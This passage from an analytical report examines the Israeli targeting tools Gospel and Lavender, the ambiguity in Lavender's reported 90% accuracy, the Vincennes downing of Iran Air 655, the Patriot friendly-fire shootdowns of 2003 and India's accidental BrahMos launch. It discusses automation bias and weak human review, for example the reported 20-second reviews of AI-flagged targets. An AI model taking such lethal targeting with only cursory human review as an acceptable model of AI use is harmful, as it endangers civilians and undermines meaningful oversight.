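| The Gospel greatly increased the number of targets (IDF) | Satellite images show damaged buildings, but not who or what proposed them | Target-bank entries with dates and the origin of each proposal |
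| The tools reduced harm to civilians (IDF) | Casualty counts, with no comparable strikes to set them against | Expected and actual civilian deaths for strikes planned with and without the tools |
| Lavender rated people (officers) | The 2023 presentation describes a very similar tool | Lavender's list of data fields, or the model's documentation |
| Lavender flagged 37,000 people (officers) | Nothing | A dated copy of the list and the score threshold in force that day |
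| Reviews took about 20 seconds (officers) | Only further interviews | Software logs of when each officer opened and approved a file |
| Lavender was not a list of people to attack (IDF) | Only further interviews | Orders to analysts, and approval files from the first weeks of the war |

The size of Lavender's list alone does not show whether the claim about 20 seconds per name is true. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour per name, the review would take 37,000 hours, which the 200 soldiers at the target-bank headquarters could complete in about 23 eight-hour shifts each. Different people may have reviewed Lavender's output, and they had other work, but careful review was probably still feasible for an army willing to wait several weeks.

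An accidental disclosure helped outsiders find a possible weakness in an Israeli targeting system. In October 2023 the IDF showed journalists a control room in Beer Sheva, where a map divided Gaza into 620 blocks and coloured each by how many residents had left. The map relied on tracking more than a million mobile phones, and officers said it informed their decisions about what to attack and with which weapons. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be data from this system in the source code of the IDF's public evacuation website. The population figures were consistent with a census taken ten years earlier, a possible weakness that the journalists could not have seen on the screen. Human Rights Watch could not confirm exactly how the IDF had used the data.

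### What "90% accurate" leaves undefined

The officers' 90% figure could mean several things. If it means that 90% of the 37,000 identifications were right, about 3,700 were wrong, but some other interpretations would give a very different number.

The sample was fairly small. Abraham reported that intelligence personnel checked several hundred randomly chosen names by hand. If they checked 300 and confirmed 270, the 95% confidence interval for the list's accuracy is 86% to 93%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 mistakes. With 900 names, the range narrows to about 3,000 to 4,500. Both ranges assume that the unit sampled the list the army later used. Officers reportedly set the score above which a person became a target. If they lowered it after the check to get more names, they would have added the least certain identifications.

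"Accurate" is also ambiguous. It might mean that 90% of the people Lavender flagged were militants, or that Lavender correctly classified 90% of everyone it screened. Suppose it screened one million people, of whom 30,000 were militants, and correctly classified 90% of the militants and 90% of the civilians. It would flag 27,000 militants and 97,000 civilians, so 78% of the people on its list would be civilians. That list would have 124,000 names, far more than the reported 37,000, so the officers probably meant the share of flagged people who were militants. But a spokesman who quoted "90% accuracy" without explanation could honestly mean either.

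The number of mistakes also depends on what the checkers counted as an error. The IDF itself says the law allows attacks on members of an organised armed group and on people who directly take part in hostilities. The checkers might instead have looked for any link to Hamas, which also employed civil servants in Gaza. If 20 of every 100 sampled people had such a link but were not lawful targets, 70% of the list would be lawful targets, and the number of mistakes would rise from 3,700 to 11,100. The checkers may also have relied on the same intercepts and phone records as the software, in which case they would have tended to repeat its errors.

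Finally, the 3,700 figure estimates how many people were wrongly listed, not how many died. The reports do not establish how many people on the list the IDF attacked, or how many wrong names its analysts removed first. If the IDF attacked half the people on the list and its analysts removed no wrong names, it would have attacked about 1,850 people by mistake. The figure also excludes people killed because they lived with or near a target. Even a perfectly accurate list could lead to many civilian deaths, especially if the army struck people at home. Another tool, called Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted operators when a flagged person reached a given place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the IDF uses a tool with this function.

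### The case for silence, and its limits

The IDF has good military reasons to keep some of this secret. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, describes signs that could raise a person's suspicion score, such as repeatedly changing phones or addresses, or sharing a chat group with a known militant. If the IDF published the signs that Lavender actually uses and how it weights them, militants would change their habits. Displaced families would still have to change phones and addresses. Civilians might then make up a larger share of the people the software flags, so disclosure could harm the people its advocates want to protect.

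That argument is weaker for summary figures, because Hamas could not do much with the sample size, the definition of an error, or the share of names that analysts rejected. Monthly rejection rates might show Hamas whether its countermeasures were working, but delaying publication by a year or two would remove most of that risk.

Legal exposure better explains the IDF's silence about summary figures. The IDF points out that the legality of a strike depends on what the commander knew beforehand, not on the results. A commander could have known an error rate measured before the strikes. If the IDF confirmed the 90% figure, critics would ask why it let officers approve people as targets so quickly when it knew that one in ten was wrong. The software had already done Israel serious political damage. In April 2024 UN special rapporteurs condemned Israel's use of the Gospel and Lavender and spoke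 of crimes against humanity, according to OECD's *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024).

Logs showing long reviews and many rejections would help the IDF. But armies at war seldom publish such records, even favourable ones, so outsiders can infer little from their absence. Publishing them would also risk committing the IDF to details while its investigators were still learning what had happened. The IDF has already run into this problem with its categorical denial about prediction, which a recorded presentation by one of its own officers had contradicted.

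Israel has been selective in what it discloses about its military AI. Marijan noted in January 2025 that it had provided little information on how its systems work. The IDF's account, even as updated in October 2026, contains no error rate, rejection rate or review time. Yet according to All Israel News' *AI boosted Israeli Air Force capabilities during Iran war*, the head of the IDF's Matzpen technology unit, Col. Rotem Beshi, has publicly credited an AI system called LOCHEM with helping to set priorities for strikes on Iran. Sylvia (2025) describes an earlier planning tool, Fire Factory, which was used in 2021 to analyse large amounts of data and plan airstrikes quickly. Tools that help to organise strikes are easier to publicize because an officer can praise them without discussing how the army decides that someone is a militant.

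The IDF's defence of its software also limits what it can say after a mistaken strike. It has insisted that a human analyst always identifies the target and a commander always approves the attack, so it would find it hard to blame Lavender for a wrong name. It could still say the analyst made an error, but then it would have to explain how carefully the analyst had checked.

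## Automated air defence: Iran Air Flight 655 and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. In August the United States publicly explained how carefully the crew had checked the target before firing. The investigation went through the crew's mistakes minute by minute and contradicted much of what the country's top military officer had told reporters. Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet.

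None of these errors involved machine learning. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, the Navy's combination of radar, computers and missiles. Both Aegis and Patriot followed rules that engineers wrote in advance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that both systems can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person firing each shot, which would make them autonomous weapons while they operate that way. But people fired at the airliner and the British jet. The *Vincennes* crew misreported correct data from their computer in 1988, and the Patriot crew believed incorrect information from theirs in 2003.

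### Seven minutes over the Gulf

In 1988 Iran and Iraq were at war, and US warships were escorting tankers through the Gulf. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the USS *Stark* in May 1987, US commanders told captains they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. In late June 1988 Iran moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft shared, and US intelligence warned of a possible attack around the 4 July weekend. On the morning of 3 July the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late.

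Rear Adm. William Fogarty led the investigation, which the US Department of Defense released as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team had Aegis tapes that recorded radar data, signals from aircraft transponders and every button the operators pressed. A transponder answers a radio query with a code. Military aircraft use Mode II codes, while any aircraft can use Mode III. The table compares the tapes with what the crew said at the time or remembered later. Times are GMT and distances are in nautical miles.

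| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away at 900 feet, Mode III code 6760 | "Unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only code 6760 | An F-14 with Mode II code 1100 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | An F-14, which the ship would engage at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Several operators recalled that it had begun to descend |
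| 06:53 | 15 miles, about 11,000 feet | Reports of falling altitude to the captain began late in this minute |
| 06:54:05 (captain turns the firing key) | 10 to 12 miles, above 12,000 feet | Descending and speeding up towards the ship |
| 06:54:43 (missile hits) | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | Several recalled 7,000 to 7,800 feet |

Standing orders applied the "assumed enemy" label to every aircraft that came from Iran. The F-14 label probably came from a badly placed query. To read an aircraft's code, the identification supervisor had to set an electronic window over it by hand. He set the window over the airport at Bandar Abbas as the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered with code 1100, and atmospheric conditions that morning could have carried its signal unusually far. US intelligence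 associated that code with Iranian F-14s, so the supervisor announced an F-14.

Others had doubts. One officer jumped up and told Capt. Will Rogers that the aircraft was possibly commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, two men identified it as a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca. They recalled telling the officer in charge of the ship's tactical decisions, who did not recall being told. The captain of the *Sides* judged the aircraft to be no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane.

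Rogers held his fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles because it was emitting no fighter radar signals, but the extra time made things worse. A petty officer began calling out the aircraft's range and reporting that its altitude was falling whenever the internal voice circuit was free, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed this on without checking his own console, which would have shown the altitude rising. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers was watching a large screen that could not display altitude in real time.

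The tapes established that the screens had not shown a descent, but Fogarty could not fully explain why trained people had reported one. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts new data to fit. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have called out ranges that others took for altitudes, or mixed up the two numbers. Better software logs would not have resolved this uncertainty, which is a form of inward opacity. Senior officers also disagreed about how much the error mattered. Gen. George Crist, who ran US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Adm. William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive.

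The crew of the *Vincennes* may have got the airliner's speed wrong because somebody looked up its old number in Aegis. The system first numbered the airliner 4474, then replaced that number with 4131, which the *Sides* was using. About three minutes later a British warship transmitted the number 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, and one operator on the *Vincennes* looked at that aircraft's data for five seconds. Its speed was 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the crew wrongly reported for the airliner, although this may be a coincidence. Fogarty concluded that no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once, but this does not rule out that somebody looked up 4474.

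Crowe wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed". *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, argues that decisions about software by procurement officials and contractors contributed to the shootdown. Both can be right, because a system can work as designed and still suit the job poorly. Crowe himself recommended showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending", and Fogarty asked the Navy to find a way to make the query window follow the aircraft.

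### Forty-seven days to correct the account

The false account reached headquarters within the hour. At 07:19 the *Vincennes* reported that it had shot down an F-14, and at 07:27 the regional US command confirmed this to its superiors. At 14:45 the command still reported a "probable F-14" but added that Flight 655 was overdue in Dubai. At 16:30 it forwarded the ship's description of an F-14 with code 1100, flying at 445 knots and 7,800 feet and descending. The airliner did not pass through 7,800 feet until about 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea, so at least one crew member had apparently remembered a real altitude reading from the wrong moment.

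Crowe gave the first detailed public account that day. He acknowledged the loss of an airliner but defended the crew's reasons for firing. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares four of his claims with Fogarty's findings. Crowe said that the plane was flying at more than 500 miles per hour, diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and outside its normal air corridor, and that electronic signals had indicated an F-14. He was apparently repeating the ship's account, since its figure of 445 knots equals 512 miles per hour and its figure of 7,800 feet falls within his range. His mistake was to present that account as fact before anyone had compared it with the tapes.

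Officers took the tapes to a Navy laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, which sent a message about the data on 8 July. Fogarty finished his report on 28 July. Some of his findings then leaked, and Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the operators had misread the radar data, but the official version still needed review by Crist on 5 August and Crowe on 18 August. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci approved it on 19 August, and the government corrected all four claims that day. The plane had been flying at about 380 knots (roughly 440 miles per hour). It had climbed throughout the flight, stayed within four miles of the centre of a 20-mile-wide corridor, and sent no military code.

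The public therefore waited 47 days for a correction, though the Navy could probably have made part of it within a week or two. It could have said provisionally that the tapes showed the aircraft climbing, before it could explain why the crew thought otherwise. But officials may have wanted to avoid giving a second account that they would also have to withdraw, and an early statement could have prejudiced the hearings, which ran from 13 to 19 July.

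Officials also defended the crew when they corrected the record. Carlucci and Crowe said that the mistakes did not come from negligence and that Iran bore heavy responsibility, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Carlucci announced changes to the Aegis displays and psychological testing for operators, but no disciplinary action. He also had an administrative censure withdrawn, as his US Department of Defense memo to Crist shows. The White House called the accident "ultimately the result of the conflict between Iran and Iraq" in a statement held by the Reagan Library (1988).

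### What the evidence could not settle with Iran

According to doc.surf's *Iran Air Flight 655*, Iran maintains that the United States shot down the aircraft recklessly and in violation of international law, after repeatedly provoking Iranian forces. Correcting the altitude did not answer that charge. If anything, it helped Iran, because it showed that the officer who passed on the false reading could have checked an accurate one at a glance.

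The tapes were better evidence that the crew had not knowingly attacked an airliner. Before Rogers turned the key, an operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a radar to guide the missiles, because a colleague had not completed the authorisation. The colleague kept pressing "engage" when the computer was prompting him to select a weapon. This looks like confusion. But the US government, which had fired the missiles, also held and analysed the tapes. Iran was in the best position to supply the flight recorder, the wreckage and the passenger list, none of which Fogarty had when he wrote his report. Each government would have needed the other's evidence for a complete account.

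The same facts about the radio warnings could support different verdicts. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, found that the *Vincennes* had used the wrong frequency and addressed a non-existent F-14. Fogarty's timeline supports part of this. The ship sent five warnings on a military distress frequency, at least one of them to an "Iranian F-14". It sent four more on the international distress frequency, which airliners can use, but addressed them to an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to be listening, and that the wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant. Crowe nevertheless called the airliner's failure to monitor the frequency and respond "significantly negligent".

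The ICAO investigation, which the agency's council ordered on 14 July 1988, gave both governments a source that neither controlled. The *Excerpts From Report of ICAO Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989) state that the airliner's crew was properly qualified and that nothing indicated they were physically or psychologically unfit. This mattered because Fogarty had listed a possible suicide attack among the reasons for Rogers's decision.

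Ronald Reagan expressed deep regret in a diplomatic note, but the United States and Iran did not settle their case at the International Court of Justice until 1996. Military Wiki's *Iran Air Flight 655* quotes the agreement as a "full and final settlement of all disputes" over the incident. The United States paid the victims' families $61.8 million, an average of $213,103 for each of the 290 dead. The Black Vault describes the payment as *ex gratia*, meaning that the payer accepts no legal duty to make it. The United States did not admit liability or formally apologise.

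### The Patriot errors of 2003

Britain was much better placed to find out what had happened to its jet. Patriot's main job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, but a battery may also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Patriot's radar tracks objects, and its computer compares their behaviour with stored criteria and shows the operators what each object appears to be. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the manufacturer, Raytheon, describing "automated operations" that a human can override.

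Just before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The descending jet met a Patriot system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew saw a symbol on its screen for one coming directly at it. The board of inquiry, in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that these criteria were very broad. They covered many missiles available worldwide, when they should have concentrated on the known threat from Iraq.

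An identification friend or foe (IFF) system is supposed to catch such errors by sending a query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. The Patriot crew queried the Tornado and got no reply. The board concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted Mode 1 codes, but the battery had not loaded them. The board counted their absence as a contributory factor, although the codes would not have saved this Tornado if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

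The battery also had poor information about the surrounding airspace. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew had about one minute to decide, and it fired, killing both airmen.

Within days, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reports that the pilot thought the battery was an enemy missile system. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the jet first. On 2 April, a Patriot classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing its pilot, Lt. Nathan White.

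### Why the crews trusted the computer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can lead "otherwise knowledgeable users" into serious and even obvious errors. Army training encouraged this bias in Patriot crews. The UK board found that the Army trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

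Such training makes sense against a heavy missile attack, when hesitation could be fatal and most alarms are real. But in Iraq, the Defense Science Board counted only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. It gives the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles as 4,000 to 1, though its counts work out to slightly over 4,500 to 1.

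Even a rare error can account for a large share of engagements when friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one for every 20,500. Because it engaged only nine ballistic missiles, friendly aircraft made up 2 of its 11 targets, or 18%. Had it engaged 900 missiles and made the same number of errors, the share would have been about 0.2%. A crew that trusted the computer equally in both cases would be far more likely to be wrong when there were few missiles.

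The Army psychologist John Hawley, quoted by Breaking Defense, wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The UK board described the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but added that the training had concentrated on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. This makes the two judgements easier to reconcile, because the crew could operate the system well but had little practice in deciding when not to trust it.

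Researchers disagree about what was mainly at fault. Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and conclude that doctrine, training and procedures can build in automation bias. *Machine Failing* blames a disconnect between Army users and software contractors during development, and argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the malfunction. That may be true of the wrong symbol, but it is less convincing about the Tornado's loss, because the UK board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had delayed firing.

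Closer contact between users and contractors would still leave a difficult design problem. The computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on missile defence in the 1980s, argued that programmers cannot write fire-control software without making assumptions about enemy weapons. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* revisits his argument. If the assumptions are too narrow, the system may miss an unfamiliar missile. Patriot's designers allowed for many possible enemies, which made the system's description of a threat broad enough to include a friendly jet.

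The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, but the *Vincennes* case suggests that this may not be enough. The ship's operators were heavily involved, and Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. A person's approval can also become routine. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical radiation machine that stopped so often, with such unhelpful error messages, that operators restarted it out of habit and gave one patient repeated overdoses. Human control works better when the person has independent evidence and enough time to use it. Rogers needed the altitude on his own screen, and the Patriot crew needed a wider picture of the aircraft returning to Kuwait.

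### Why the Tornado's loss did not save the F/A-18

On the day the Tornado was lost, British military spokesman Capt. Al Lockwood confirmed that a Patriot battery had engaged it. He promised "rapid steps" to find out why and prevent it from happening again, according to PBS NewsHour's *British Fighter Downed by American Patriot Missile* (2003). The F/A-18 was lost about ten days later.

The ten days between the two shootdowns left very little time to diagnose the problem. The most obvious fix, tightening the criteria for anti-radiation missiles, would not have saved the F/A-18, because the computer mistook that aircraft for a ballistic missile. The errors shared broader causes, including training that taught crews to trust the software and weak exchange of data between air defence systems. The Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone".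 Connecting the batteries properly would have taken much longer than ten days.

Commanders could have acted without a complete diagnosis, for example by sending returning aircraft along routes away from the batteries. The UK board noted that the Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures, but that these had been written without taking account of where the batteries were and where their missiles could reach. The board also thought the instructions for aircraft without working IFF were misleading. Better routes would have had relatively few drawbacks. Ordering crews to hold fire for longer would have been riskier, because they were protecting troops from missiles that might have carried chemical warheads, and none of the missiles Patriot engaged caused any damage or deaths.

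Encrypted IFF had already performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, and the Defense Science Board wrote that it remained "puzzled" that nobody had mustered enough support for a lasting fix. FlightGlobal reported that Britain attributed the Tornado's loss to "unique circumstances". This is only partly right, because unreliable identification was a recurring problem, even though the exact combination of faults may have been unique.

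### Good records and good relations

Trust between the allies made the British investigation easier. Investigators had the wreckage, the Tornado's data recorder and statements from US witnesses, and the UK board wrote that it could not have produced such an accurate account without the US Army's help. Britain did not have to ask whether the Americans had meant to kill its airmen, so its investigators could concentrate on how the shootdown happened. In his investigation of Flight 655, Fogarty had excellent data from the US side but little from Iran, which had little reason to accept his interpretation.

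Even so, the allies emphasised different causes. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed its rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). On the same day, 14 May 2004, the British defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, though he included the transponder among the causes (Caplin, 2004). The UK board's list included the Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training. The accounts are compatible, but someone who read only the American one could conclude that the main problem was in the British aircraft.

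Both accounts came almost fourteen months after the Tornado's loss, nearly nine times as long as the United States took to correct its story about Flight 655. Trust between allies had kept the delay from becoming a diplomatic crisis, but nobody had yet worked out what to warn the next pilot about. The Defense Science Board was still hearing a new assessment of the F/A-18 incident in March 2004, eleven months after White's death. In its public summary, the board concluded that the friendly-fire incidents often left "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure".

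## India's accidental missile launch into Pakistan, 2022

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. AI played no part in the launch, which was a human error, and the missile apparently flew a preloaded route. But India, which took two days to say anything, had to explain an unplanned action to a hostile neighbour with nuclear weapons, without the trust that had helped Britain and the United States investigate the loss of the Tornado.

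### The flight and the admission

Pakistan's air force detected a fast object near the Indian town of Sirsa at 6:43:43 p.m. Pakistani time. According to a reconstruction in the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022), it flew southwest for 70 to 80 kilometres, turned northwest, and crossed the border at 6:46:45. It crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu at 6:50:29, after 3 minutes and 44 seconds in Pakistani airspace. It damaged civilian property but injured nobody. According to Dawn (2022), an air force officer told reporters that the missile had flown at 40,000 feet, while airliners in the area were at 35,000 to 42,000 feet.

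Pakistan probably missed the start of the flight. Indian officials later said that the missile came from near Ambala, about 175 kilometres from Sirsa. The Federation of American Scientists finds Ambala more likely than Sirsa, because India has a known BrahMos base near Ambala and none near Sirsa. At its usual speed, the missile would have been in the air for about three and a half minutes before Pakistan detected it. Pakistan's figures are also hard to reconcile. Its officials gave a speed of Mach 2.5 to 3, but said that the missile covered 124 kilometres inside Pakistan, which works out at an average of slightly under Mach 2 at that height. The missile may have slowed as it fell.

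On the evening of 10 March, Maj. Gen. Babar Iftikhar, the Pakistani military's spokesman, told reporters that the object was "most probably a missile" and "certainly unarmed", and that India should explain it. India's defence ministry said the next day that "a technical malfunction led to the accidental firing of a missile" during routine maintenance. It called the incident "deeply regrettable" and announced an inquiry, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). On 23 August, the Indian Air Force identified the missile as a BrahMos. It said the government had dismissed three officers who caused the launch by departing from standard procedures, Business Standard reported.

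### From technical malfunction to human error

India first blamed a technical malfunction but dropped that explanation within a week. On 15 March Defence Minister Rajnath Singh told Parliament only that the accident had happened "during routine maintenance and inspection", according to Rediff (2022). The Wire noticed that he had not mentioned a malfunction. Unnamed Indian officials soon blamed human error.

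The Federation of American Scientists points out that India had a financial reason to prefer this version. In January 2022, India had agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million, and a careless crew would worry other buyers less than a faulty missile. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but evidence from a later court case supports the revised account.

Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, one of the dismissed officers, challenged the decision in the Delhi High Court. The Air Force's reply, reported by The Economic Times, drew on an inquiry that had examined 16 witnesses. The missiles were on a mobile launcher due to travel by road as part of an inspection. Before it moved, the convoy commander failed to make sure that the "combat connectors" joining the missiles to a junction box were disconnected. The Air Force also told the court that the crew knew about the connectors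 and failed to stop the launcher's commander from "committing an unsafe act of launching the Combat Missile", according to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024).

NDTV reported that the missile was fired during a simulation exercise. One possible inference is that someone rehearsed a launch while the launcher was still connected to live missiles. That connection alone cannot explain the launch, because Indian defence sources said that someone would also have had to bypass safety locks and enter launch codes.

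Sharma, the unit's engineering officer, accused an air commodore and a squadron leader of overriding on-screen warnings, including a bright red one about firing a live weapon. He also said the procedures were unclear about who had to disconnect the missiles, and that nobody had told him about a late change to the mission. The Air Force denied that the air commodore was responsible for the unit's operations and said Sharma had watched everything from inside the launcher. In April 2025 the case was still open and neither side had filed its written submissions, according to an order in the Delhi High Court's *Ex-Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma versus Union of India & Ors* (2025).

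The dispute is good evidence that people caused the launch. Sharma had strong reason to allege a fault in the missile, since one might have cleared him, but he blamed his colleagues and the procedures instead. He and the Air Force agree on human error despite their opposing interests, which is more convincing than India's announcements alone.

### The channels that existed

India and Pakistan have a hotline between their armies' directors general of military operations. The Stimson Center's *Political incentives will determine the next India-Pakistan missile agreement* (2024) notes that in February 2021 the two officers promised to use it to "resolve any unforeseen situation or misunderstanding". The governments also agreed in 2005 to set up a line between their foreign secretaries, according to Rediff's *Indo-Pak to notify before missile tests* (2005).

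India did not use the military hotline after the launch, and air force officials instead shut down the missile systems to prevent further launches, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022). The shutdown was a sensible first step, but it would not have stopped another officer from calling Pakistan. Pakistan could have called too, and the Stimson Center faults both countries for leaving their hotlines unused.

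A 2005 agreement between India and Pakistan on missile tests did not cover the accident, because it applies only to planned tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles, and the BrahMos is a cruise missile. The *Agreement Between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires each country to give at least three days' notice, through its foreign office and high commission, before the start of a five-day test window. The missile's planned path must also stay at least 40 kilometres from the border. Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, contrasts the notice rule with the 48 hours that India took to admit the accident.

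Extending the agreement to cruise missiles would have had a smaller benefit. If India had been required to announce every cruise missile test, Pakistan could largely have ruled out an ordinary test when an unannounced missile appeared. It would still have needed a telephone call to determine whether the launch was an accident or an attack.

By March 2024 the two countries had still not agreed on such an extension. The Stimson Center explains that India presents its cruise missiles as non-nuclear, and that treating them like ballistic missiles would undermine that position. A new agreement would also look like a concession to Pakistan's criticism.

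### Why India may have stayed silent

India has never publicly explained the two-day delay. The evidence for each likely reason is indirect.

Officials may have stayed quiet because they did not yet know the cause. They opened an inquiry to find it, and their first explanation did not last. Singh also told Parliament that India had "later learnt" where the missile landed. But we can only infer that this uncertainty kept them quiet, and it would not have been a good reason. India could have said that the launch was an accident and that no more missiles were coming, and left the cause for later.

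Embarrassment is another possible reason for delaying a call. In March 2023 a government lawyer told the Delhi High Court that "we stood embarrassed before the international community", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. The remark describes how the government felt afterwards, but it does not show that anyone delayed a call because of embarrassment.

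Officials may also have wanted to protect details of the weapon. The Wire reported that Singh's statement of 15 March did not name the missile, its launch site or the service that fired it. In 2023 the government told the court that trying the officers by court martial would have been "inexpedient", partly because the evidence was sensitive and foreigners wanted to know the practical details of the firing, according to Business Today's *BrahMos accidental firing into Pakistan cost India Rs 24 crore* (2023). Secrecy therefore affected how India handled the case later, but it explains the first two days less well, because a short call need not have revealed anything Pakistan could not learn from its radar and the wreckage.

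### Pakistan's questions and India's answer

Before India admitted the launch, Pakistan had asked for a transparent investigation and for India to share the outcome, according to Newsweek Pakistan. On 12 March, it demanded a joint investigation. It summoned India's chargé d'affaires, the head of the Indian mission in Islamabad, and told him that an internal inquiry was not enough because the missile had landed in Pakistan. Pakistan's Press Information Department's *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (2022) also lists seven questions for India. The table shows what has since become public.

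| Pakistan's question | What is public | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| What prevents accidental launches, and what happened this time? | The missiles were still connected, and the launcher's commander launched one | The Air Force's reply to the Delhi High Court |
| What type of missile was it? | A BrahMos | The Air Force's statement of August 2022 |
| What was its path, and why did it turn into Pakistan? | It followed a path meant for a conflict | Unnamed Indian defence sources |
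| Did it have a self-destruct mechanism? | Apparently not | The Federation of American Scientists |
| Does India keep missiles ready to fire during maintenance? | These missiles were still connected during an inspection | The Air Force's reply to the court |
| Why did India not tell Pakistan immediately? | Nothing | |
| Did the armed forces or "some rogue elements" handle the missile? | Air force officers who departed from procedures | The Air Force's statement of August 2022 |

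India never agreed to the joint investigation that Pakistan demanded. When India announced the dismissals, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied in *Pakistan rejects India's purported closure of the incident* (2022) that India had not responded to the demand and had evaded Pakistan's questions. The Indian Air Force gave its fullest account of the cause to a court in India, because it had to defend the dismissals.

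A joint investigation would have provided credible evidence that the launch was an accident, because a government that had planned it would be unlikely to let its rival's experts question the crew and examine the launcher's records. But those experts would also have learned how India stores, moves and fires one of its main missiles, which Pakistan would have wanted to know even without the accident. India could have offered less, perhaps a log of the crew's commands with the guidance data removed. Pakistan could in turn have shared its radar track, which Indian officials disputed.

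Even the court documents did not persuade everyone. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani think tank, argued that the launch could not have been an accident because Sharma had called the BrahMos a "live weapon". This is a poor argument, since a crew can fire a live weapon by mistake. But it shows that details supporting an honest explanation can also give a suspicious reader new reasons to doubt it.

### Why the incident did not escalate

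According to Indian media cited by the Federation of American Scientists, Pakistan's air force suspended all military and civilian flights for nearly six hours and put frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert. The bases stayed on alert until 14 March, three days after India's admission. Bloomberg's sources said Pakistan had also prepared to fire a similar missile at India, but held back because an initial assessment suggested something was wrong. Neither government has confirmed this.

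Pakistan had good reasons for restraint. There was only one missile, and it did not explode, killed nobody, and landed where there was no sensitive installation. A deliberate attack would probably have looked very different, so Pakistan could judge the launch a likely accident before India said anything. Its spokesman did not accuse India of an attack.

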